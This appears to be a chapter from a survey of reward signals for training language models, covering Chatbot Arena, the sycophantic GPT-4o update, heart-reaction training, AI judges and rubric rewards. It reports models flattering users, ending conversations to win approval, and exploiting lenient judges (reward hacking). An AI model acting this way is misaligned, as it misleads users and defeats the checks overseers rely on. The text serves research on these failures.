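Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, became the best-known ranking based on public votes. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the site reveals their names only after the visitor has voted. The site fits the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes, giving each model one score. A model 400 points ahead of another should win ten times as often as it loses, and a model 70 points ahead should win 60 per cent of votes. *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, describes human satisfaction as the "ultimate end-to-end metric".

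Blind voting prevents a famous name from winning votes, and visitors keep supplying new questions, which makes the answers hard to memorise. The site's organisers found that visitors mostly agreed with expert raters. However, the earlier analysis of almost 50,000 votes found that voters favoured long and heavily formatted answers. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, tried to separate this preference from the rest of the score in *Does style matter?* (2024).

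*Style control* adds terms to the regression that rates models from user votes, to account for differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. Suppose one model beats another 60 per cent of the time and usually writes more. Its lead is 0.41 in log-odds, the scale the regression uses. If the regression estimates from votes across the whole site that a length difference of this size is worth 0.30 by itself, only 0.11 is credited to the model itself. Its rating lead shrinks from 70 points to about 18, equivalent to winning just under 53 per cent of votes. The regression can separate the effect of length from that of the model because the same model writes longer answers in some contests than in others.

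Style control moved GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose. Length had a much larger effect than any kind of formatting. In a later post, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added terms for emojis and emotional tone, but warned that a positive tone and a good answer may go together for reasons the regression can't capture. The same is true of length, so if a question needs a long answer, style control removes credit that the model has earned.

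### Llama 4 and the Leaderboard Illusion

Style control adjusts the score after the vote, but it doesn't stop a developer from building a model to win votes. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score of 1417, ranking second. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. The Arena's organisers said Meta should have been clearer that this version was customised for human preference, and they updated their policies. When they added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

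Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site in the run-up to the release. They examined two million contests and 243 models, and argued that a few large companies had gained an advantage by testing many variants and publishing only the best score. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would, on average, score about two standard errors above its true level. This inflation is a regressional failure, and it fades as new votes come in. A chatty style that voters like gives a longer-lasting advantage because it keeps winning new votes.

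The large companies also received far more data. Singh estimates that Google received 19.2 per cent of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7 per cent. The researchers also trained a model on mixtures with increasing shares of the site's data. As the share rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Because the test resembles the training data, the gain shows that a developer can train for the Arena, but not whether the model also improved on other tasks.

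The organisers replied that any developer could test models before release, and that they had not treated one company unfairly just because another chose to submit more models. This answers the complaint about equal access better than the complaint about selection, because a published best-of-27 score misleads readers even if every developer may produce one. Several of the critics disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the site. The critics' main proposal is to publish the score of every variant tested.

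### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had become too sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals in training, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of the user and brought in more recent data.

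Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the user signal has 20 per cent of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.86 to 0.66. At 50 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65. The order reverses at 40 per cent, so a modest change in the weights can change which answer training encourages.

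Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests, which generally looked good, and gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh the favourable results against the testers' impression, which nobody had quantified. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

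OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had put too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The company then made sycophancy tests part of its release process and said it would block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good.

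OpenAI published no measurements and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much that signal contributed. The user trial's failure is easier to explain. The trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, the same kinds of approval that the new reward encouraged, so a model trained to win approval should do well on it.

### Training on heart reactions

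*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports figures from Meta that OpenAI's account lacks. The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict the probability that a user would attach a heart to a message from Meta's chatbot. Users do this for only about one message in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts because new users who gave more of them were somewhat more likely to be active the following week. Across ten versions of the chatbot not trained on the reward model's score, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of hearts.

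The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three gave the helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward a weight of 0.3, but the weight of the heart reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on heart reward | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
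|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The method worked in the sense that real users gave more hearts, but a heart was a poor stand-in for a good answer. The rise in real hearts distinguishes this result from the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. The 28 per cent increase amounts to only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, while the helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent across the prompts used to measure it.

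People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Models trained on these hearts therefore tended to end conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the most heavily trained version responded to a series of meaningless messages by repeatedly saying goodbye. This is another causal failure, because saying goodbye doesn't make a conversation good. Answers also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed because the researchers had checked for a length bias beforehand.

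Han and colleagues also report that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. Its training data included correct answers that users had given hearts, but users who don't check an answer can only reward it for seeming correct. Hearts would be little help to a developer who wanted a model to understand its subject.

### What users rate highly

Two studies from early 2026 examined what people approve of. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 models requests for personal advice. People who had answered the same requests endorsed the user's actions or plans in 39 per cent of cases. The models' endorsement rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher, according to a chart described by The Decoder, a technology news site. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the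 writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. The model affirmed what half of them had done and disapproved of what the rest had done. On a seven-point scale, those it affirmed judged themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Across the experiments, participants rated the affirming answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They often described the models that agreed with them as "objective" or "fair".

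Cheng and colleagues compared an approving model with a disapproving one, without a neutral model. They found that people tended to take neutral answers as approval. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the affirmation may have been deserved. This matters less in the other two experiments, which used conflicts where the crowd had already judged the person to be in the wrong. The effects were larger in those experiments.

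*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, examined conversations with Claude for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation will distort a user's beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgments and personal decisions to the model. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that someone is persecuting them, or write all of their romantic messages. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated during ordinary use, those with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

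The ratings were also above average when the transcript showed that a user had adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted against their own values on the model's advice, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". Users who sent such a message had seen the result, but those with a false belief may not have known that anything was wrong. The difference is partly due to how the groups were selected, because the researchers often identified the second group by its expressions of regret. They also couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a different answer.

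A reward model doesn't necessarily reproduce this preference in full. Sharma, McCain and colleagues used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to provoke disempowering behaviour. Anthropic had trained the model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. With this selection, the share of disempowering answers hardly rose or fell.

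People do not always prefer a chatbot that agrees with them more. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, and others with one told to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot supported the user's leaning in 62 per cent of the points it raised, and the more sycophantic one in 77 per cent. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

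This is consistent with the experiment on personal conflicts, because the ordinary chatbot already agreed with people most of the time. Users may prefer agreement to disapproval but not want ever more of it. If so, training on approval would increase a model's flattery only up to some level. The GPT-4o update suggests that training can push a model past that level, at least for a few days.

### How sycophantic are the models of 2026?

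Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the main consumer models of September 2026. Every model gave more reasons for the user's leaning than against it. This imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024, which counts against the fear that competition for users makes each generation more flattering, but also means that the companies haven't removed the problem. Scores within the Gemini family show no steady trend either. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0.

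Measured sycophancy depends heavily on the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used short probes like those of 2023 and found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, probe and prompting method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed none in any combination. But in *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tests models that handle images as well as text, the same model had overall sycophancy rates of 40 to 52 per cent. Developers may have trained away familiar failures, such as giving in to "Are you sure?", without removing the underlying tendency.

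A model may change its answer whenever someone repeats a question, so a change after a user's challenge is not always sycophancy. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) therefore pairs each challenge with a control conversation in which only the user's line differs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. Tests on anonymous questions may therefore understate how sycophantic an assistant is with users it remembers.

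### When approval is informative

Users' ratings do have value, because only the user knows whether a letter sounds like them or an explanation was too technical. OpenAI still considers the thumbs signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A programmer who runs the suggested code and sees it fail has a better reason for a thumbs-down than a hurried rater does. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot improved people's accuracy on questions with a right answer, despite its slant. It also brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, although 82 per cent of the experts surveyed had expected it to drive them apart.

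Ratings are least informative when people judge an answer before they can see its consequences, or when the answer concerns their own conduct. One remedy is to ask users later. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, and Han and colleagues suggest training on trust or on whether users come back. But these measures are also proxies, and in Cheng's experiments, people told they were in the right trusted the model more and were 13 per cent more inclined to return to it.

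## AI judges and written rubrics as rewards, 2023 to 2026

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer the policy generates, far more scores than users or paid raters can supply. In one training run described below, a policy generated 16 answers to each of 12,519 medical questions and went through the questions five times, producing about a million answers in a day and a half. A person grading one answer a minute would need about eight years of full-time work to score them all. Developers therefore turned to *AI judges*, language models that grade the answers of other models, first to compare models and then to train them.

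A reward model is as fast as an AI judge, but it learns from comparisons that people have to make first, and it gives a number without reasons. An AI judge follows written instructions, so a developer can change what it rewards by editing a sentence. It can also be used on tasks that have no answer key, such as essays and medical advice.

### How one model grades another

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, from the group that ran Chatbot Arena, introduced the method of using a language model to judge answers in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). In pairwise judging, the judge reads a question with two answers and picks the better one. In scored judging, it reads one answer and gives it a mark, for example from 1 to 5. Marks suit training better because scoring 16 answers takes 16 marks, while comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons.

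Researchers soon found that AI judges have biases. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) and *What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) list many of them. Judges react to the order of the answers, favour long answers and text like their own, and tend to be lenient. They may also give a different verdict when asked again. When a judge marks several qualities at once, its view of one affects its marks for the others, as happened with Hosking's crowdworkers, who marked irrelevant answers as less factual.

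Some of these faults have simple remedies, such as showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results, or asking about each quality in a separate request. Errors in judging length are harder to fix. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 artificial chatbot conversations with known labels. It recognised 70 per cent of the answers labelled as too short but only 14 per cent of those labelled as too long. Training a policy on such a judge does little to discourage overlong answers.

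The same model was reasonably good at marking college chemistry. It agreed with the human graders on 78 per cent of 819 decisions about whether students' answers met particular criteria, and on 81 per cent when the prompt included five marked examples. A much smaller model that other researchers had trained on this kind of marking reached 87 per cent.

Rao and Callison-Burch also had two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, check reports by AI research assistants against 931 criteria. The judges gave the same verdict 78.5 per cent of the time. They disagreed most often on criteria about critical analysis, where a grader most needs to follow an argument. The disagreement rate was 28 per cent for those criteria and about 15 per cent for criteria about listing things or about depth. These categories are rough because the researchers sorted the criteria by keyword.

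### Turning a rubric into a reward

A *rubric* is a written list of weighted criteria. It replaces the question "How good is this answer?" with narrower ones that a judge can answer yes or no. Anisha Gunjal and colleagues proposed training on such scores in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), with a separate rubric for each prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. Let *w* be the weight of a criterion, positive for something wanted and negative for something unwanted, and let *g* be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The reward is

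*R* = [Σ(*w* > 0) *w g* + Σ(*w* < 0) |*w*| (1 − *g*)] / Σ|*w*|

The answer earns the weight of each wanted feature it has and each unwanted feature it avoids. The reward is the sum of these weights divided by the total weight of all the features, so it lies between 0 and 1. The table uses a made-up rubric to score two explanations of why a lake freezes from the top. The short answer is the physicist's "density maximum at 4 °C, and ice floats". The long answer is the fluent recited one, plus a false claim that seawater is also densest at 4 °C.

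| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that fresh water is densest at about 4 °C | +5 | yes | yes |
| Explains why the coldest water stays on top | +4 | no | yes |
| Says that ice insulates the water beneath | +2 | no | yes |
| Makes a false claim about water | −4 | no | yes |
| Reward | | 9/15 = 0.60 | 11/15 = 0.73 |

The long answer wins despite its error, and gets full marks if the judge overlooks it. Without the remark about seawater, the answer would deserve full marks under this rubric, even though producing it takes only a good memory.

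The choice of formula also affects the scores. Under this one, an empty answer earns 4/15, or 0.27, for making no false claim. Rao and Callison-Burch instead subtract penalties from the credit and divide by the positive weights alone, which gives the empty answer 0, the short answer 0.45 and the long one 0.64.

Rubrics make rewards easier to inspect because a developer can see which criterion earned credit. But the policy can still learn to satisfy the judge without satisfying the criterion, or to satisfy every criterion while writing a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these two problems. Three of the six researchers had helped propose rubric-based rewards in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

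### A policy that learns its judge's mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on medical questions and separately on scientific ones. A single AI judge, which they call the verifier, supplied the reward. They used a panel of three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) only for evaluation. The panel marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference between its marks and the reward came from the verifier.

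The researchers repeated the training with two judges: GPT-4o-mini, the weak one, and GPT-OSS-120B, a strong open model from OpenAI that costs much more to run. Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria that the judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated what share of this new credit, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
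|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credit that the panel rejected, medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
| New credit that the panel rejected, science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no trend |
| HealthBench score at the start, peak and end (medicine) | 0.214, 0.293, 0.277 | 0.214, 0.319, 0.316 |

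With the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's marks levelled off. The panel gave better marks to larger versions of the policy, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but the rejected share of their new credit rose by about the same 25 points.

The share could rise even if the policy was not learning to exploit the judge, because random errors by the judge make up more of whatever is new once real improvements run out. The last row of the table is better evidence of exploitation. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gain after step 200. This is the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models, though the drop here is small and comes from a single training run.

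To find out how the judges went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each of 53,447 mistaken credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36 per cent, the criterion asked for several things and the judge accepted some of them. It might credit an answer for saying that water is densest at 4 °C *and* explaining what follows when the answer gives only the temperature.
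- In 35 per cent, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had said it.
- In 29 per cent, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the exact claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A better judge seems to make fewer errors of the same kinds. A charitable human reader also makes all three kinds of error when filling in what the writer probably meant. They are serious in a test of understanding because the judge gives credit for the connections between facts when the answer supplies only the facts.

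A panel of three leading models is too expensive for many developers, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to tell when to stop training. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write ten answers to each question, and measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. A small gap means the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric. In all four runs, the gap tended to narrow as the panel's marks rose and widen as they fell (a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 in magnitude), and it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's best mark. The weak judge's reward could not be used to decide when to stop, because it was highest at or near the end of training.

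In the same experiment, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when the medical rubric was in its prompt, while the policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. The rubric gives away many of the answers, since about half its weight goes to specific facts that it states. But it also shows the model what an answer must list to score well, and training may partly consist of learning to guess that.

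### A better judge with an incomplete rubric

In medicine, with the strong judge, the reward and the panel's marks rose together. Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the three panel models to compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 per cent. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how the answers had changed.

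| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The strong judge still helped, because training with the weak one lowered overall quality more than twice as much. But even in the best of the four runs, on science questions, the trained policy won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons made without the rubric.

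The researchers trace the problem to what the rubrics reward. They sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a clear style, and 8.6 per cent to avoiding faults. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6 per cent of the criteria for including something to meeting 42.5 per cent, while the share they met for avoiding faults fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Disclaimers such as advice to consult a doctor increased most, from 26 to 60 per cent, probably because a policy can attach them to almost any answer.

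The writer of a rubric can list what a good answer should contain, but can't foresee every way an answer might mislead, wander or exaggerate. A general criterion can cover part of this, and some of the rubrics included one, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements". But such criteria had only 3.6 per cent of the weight, and to apply them a judge must check every claim, which is much harder than finding a required fact in the text.

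Mahmoud and colleagues point out that the evidence for this explanation is correlational, because they did not retrain the policy on rebalanced rubrics. Answers to a given prompt that satisfied more presence criteria were longer and contained more false claims, but the *proportion* of false claims hardly changed. The trained policy seems to have made more errors mainly by making more claims. This is a milder fault than becoming less reliable sentence by sentence, though a patient who reads the whole answer still encounters more errors.

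The judges without a rubric were still told to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions probably favoured the untrained model's shorter answers to some extent. On HealthBench's questions, the same judges with the same instructions found a much smaller decline, from 4.64 to 4.41 overall. The policy's answers to these questions grew less, to about 1.7 times their original length, which is a likelier reason for the smaller decline than the one Mahmoud and colleagues give. They connect it to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but the policy had not trained on those rubrics, so the rubrics can't have changed how it wrote.

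Because all these verdicts come from models, the researchers checked the panel's marks against those of medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. They used a score that counts passes and fails equally, with 100 for perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, similar to the agreement other studies report between human experts. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80 in both fields, so this check does not show that the panel was right where the two disagreed. The 15 to 28 per cent of new credit that the panel rejected may therefore overstate the strong judge's errors. The weak judge scored 76 and 75, so there is better reason to attribute the disagreements in its runs to its errors. No doctors compared the answers from before and after training, which would be the most direct test.

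### Literary nonsense

Medical rubrics consist largely of facts that a doctor could check, but developers also want models to write well, and there is no such list of facts for good writing. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* reports experiments by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Heilig began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then added words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models many times to rate each version out of 10 for literary quality.

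The most extreme versions were almost meaningless. One contained the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently rated such nonsense above plainer text, even with reasoning switched on. When Heilig added nonsense phrases to an argument, the models' marks for it also rose or fell, so the effect isn't limited to matters of taste.

Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025 and later noticed that GPT's responses described some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment". He thought this suggested that someone at OpenAI had trained the model to recognise them. If so, the fix covered only particular phrases and did not remove the preference for nonsense, which he found again in later models.

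Henry Shevlin, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, agreed that such phrases can short-circuit a model's judgment but doubted that people are very different. Readers do respond to things other than the text. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) cites experiments in which people rated identical articles as less meaningful and less trustworthy when they were labelled as machine-written. But even if people and models were equally easy to impress, a judge used for training faces a much harder test than an ordinary reader, because the policy can try a million answers on it and any phrase that raises the score becomes more common.

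Moëll's experiments suggest that an AI judge's scores depend on more than fancy words. He took five passages by well-known authors, made six damaged versions of each and had DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, rate the results out of 10. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the score by only 0.4 points on average, while simplifying the structure lowered it by 2.8 and making the voice generic lowered it by 2.3. This seems to conflict with Heilig's results, but the two researchers used different models and made opposite changes. A judge may take few points off a well-built paragraph for plain words and still give an empty one a higher score for rare words.

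The passages' fame may also have helped keep their scores up. When DeepSeek rated the openings of five literary classics, its written reasoning included the name of the author or the work for four of them. Recognition can't fully explain the scores, because making all the damaging changes at once lowered them by 5.6 points. The reasoning was also not a reliable guide to the scores, since it included praise for vocabulary, which barely affected them.

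### Scoring creativity

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared an AI judge with ordinary readers. They used 100 short stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 written by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. 115 people rated stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who had written them. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, did the same, rating each quality in a separate request.

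| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

Readers found the two sets about equally creative. The judge gave every AI story full marks for creativity and originality, so its scores would be useless as a reward for training on either quality. If all the answers to a prompt get the same score, none beats the average and the policy learns nothing. The judge was favouring machine-written prose in general, since none of the stories came from Llama, though Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference.

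On the human stories, the judge's marks were only weakly related to the readers'. The rank correlation was 0.31 for elaboration (richness of detail), 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge's creativity marks were most closely tied to its elaboration marks, while the readers' creativity marks depended more on novelty, originality and surprise. This looks like the rubric problem again, since a judge can find detail in the text, but surprise depends on what the reader expected.

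The Creativity Index, a calculated score of how much of a text is absent from a huge collection of web pages, did no better. Its correlation with readers' creativity ratings was 0.07. A text may score high because it is original or merely because it is odd.

The study's design partly explains its poor results for AI judges. Llama 3.3 was an old model by August 2026, when the study appeared. The model's marks were so close to 5 that they could hardly correlate with anything, and each story had only about two human ratings, so even a perfect judge would have agreed with them imperfectly. Results also vary considerably between judges. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed well with two human raters, while GPT-4o agreed less and tended to favour texts written by models.

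Consistency is easier to achieve than agreement with readers. Wang (2026), in *SAGE*, had models score 100 short stories for qualities such as emotional depth and philosophical sophistication, and reports more than 94 per cent agreement between raters. Scores based on information about a story were also nearly the same as scores based on its content. Wang counts this in the method's favour, but the scores may equally reflect the stories' reputations. Half of the stories were canonical works, and a model that had learned critics' opinions of them in pretraining could repeat those opinions consistently.

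### Credit only for what the answer contains

Some remedies address the judge's tendency to fill in what an answer leaves out. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) describe a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The judge gives credit even though the model only says that guidelines differ between regions.

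To see how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever satisfied the criterion, leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0 per cent of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the general remarks and kept the required content, the two judges gave credit 93.1 and 95.0 per cent of the time, differences of only 11 points for GPT-4o-mini and 25 for GPT-5.4-mini. Some deletions may have been incomplete, which would make the judges look worse than they are, but this is unlikely to explain most of the result.

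A single mistaken credit can reverse what the policy learns from an answer. Suppose four answers deserve 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, and the judge wrongly adds 0.2 to the last. Its score of 0.5 is now above the new average of 0.45, so training makes it more probable. Its correct score of 0.3 would have been below the average of 0.4, and training would have made it less probable.

In Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, the judge gives each criterion three marks from 0 to 1, for whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest mark counts. If a criterion requires asking where the patient lives, a remark about regional differences earns nothing, even if the judge thinks it satisfies the criterion, because it doesn't ask the question. An answer with a wrong figure contains the required kind of information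 but still fails because the figure is wrong.

The method also rewrites loose criteria during training, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". Each revision must improve agreement with reference judgments on held-out cases, which makes it harder for the rubric to drift towards whatever the policy already does. Criteria that the policy often fails gain weight, but a minor criterion can't outweigh an essential one.

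Two further parts of MetaRubric come closer to testing understanding. In the first, each training prompt has a twin with one relevant fact changed, such as the patient's age, and with its own rubric. A policy that gives both patients the same stock advice loses credit wherever the changed fact matters. This rewards Hills's fourth ability, drawing the right conclusion from a changed premise. In the second, a small separate model answers multiple-choice questions using only the policy's answer, and vague assurances don't help it choose.

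On PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions with known answers, policies trained with MetaRubric were 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than those trained with an ordinary rubric judge. The gain on the hardest HealthBench questions was about 3 points. The PubMedQA result is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a judge's impression of the prose. But MetaRubric changes many things at once, and its three marks still come from an AI judge, which may be wrong about what an answer contains.

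### Experts and programs

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, built a rubric from experts' judgments. Working at the investment company Vanguard, they trained a small model to rewrite users' questions as better search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned these explanations into four criteria, such as keeping the user's intent and important names. Before using the AI judge for training, they checked it against expert grades that it had not been given.

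The reward combined the judge's marks with a program's measure of whether the search found passages containing the right answer. Part of the benefit came from finer grades. Suppose a rewrite succeeds one time in ten, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The chance that eight attempts all fail is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43 per cent, and the policy learns nothing from such a group. In the experiments, only 6.5 per cent of groups had any difference in scores under the simple reward, compared with 44 per cent under the combined one.

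The combined reward improved two standard measures of search quality by up to 6 and 6.7 per cent. These measures check whether the right passages ranked near the top of the results, so the measured gains don't depend on the opinion of the judge that supplied part of the reward. But the part of the reward that came from the program measured nearly the same thing, and it was also finer than pass or fail, so the gains can't all be attributed to the rubric.

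*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) minimizes the judge's role in training a model to answer questions about images. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as the time on a clock, a language model copies the value from the answer without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. An AI judge handles the remaining criteria without seeing the image, because if it could see the image, it might work out the solution itself and credit an answer that never states it. An answer that fails an essential criterion gets no reward, however many minor ones it meets. If the rubric about the lake made the ban on false claims essential, the long answer's reward would drop from 0.73 to zero.

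Across 15 benchmarks, this reward raised average scores by 0.8 to 1.7 points over a reward for checkable answers alone. The gains are modest, but the method they improved on already worked well. A program can replace the judge in checking a time, a number or the position of an object, but the judge still has to assess whether an explanation follows from its premises.

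## Answers that a program can check, 2024 to 2026

Reward models, user ratings and AI judges all turn an opinion into a score. In mathematics and programming, developers can often use a program to check the answer instead. For example, a few lines of code can check whether a model's answer to 17 × 24 is 408. A *verifiable reward* is a score from such a program, which may compare an answer with a key, run code against tests or check a formal proof. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the name to the training recipe for Tülu 3, an open model from late 2024. DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular a few months later, and most open reasoning models now rely on it.

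### How a checked answer becomes a reward

Training starts from problems whose answers the developers already know. The policy writes several solutions to each problem and marks the final answer in each, usually with a box. A program compares that answer with the known one and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Training subtracts the average reward from each reward, as before, but the usual method also divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. If two of eight solutions match, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

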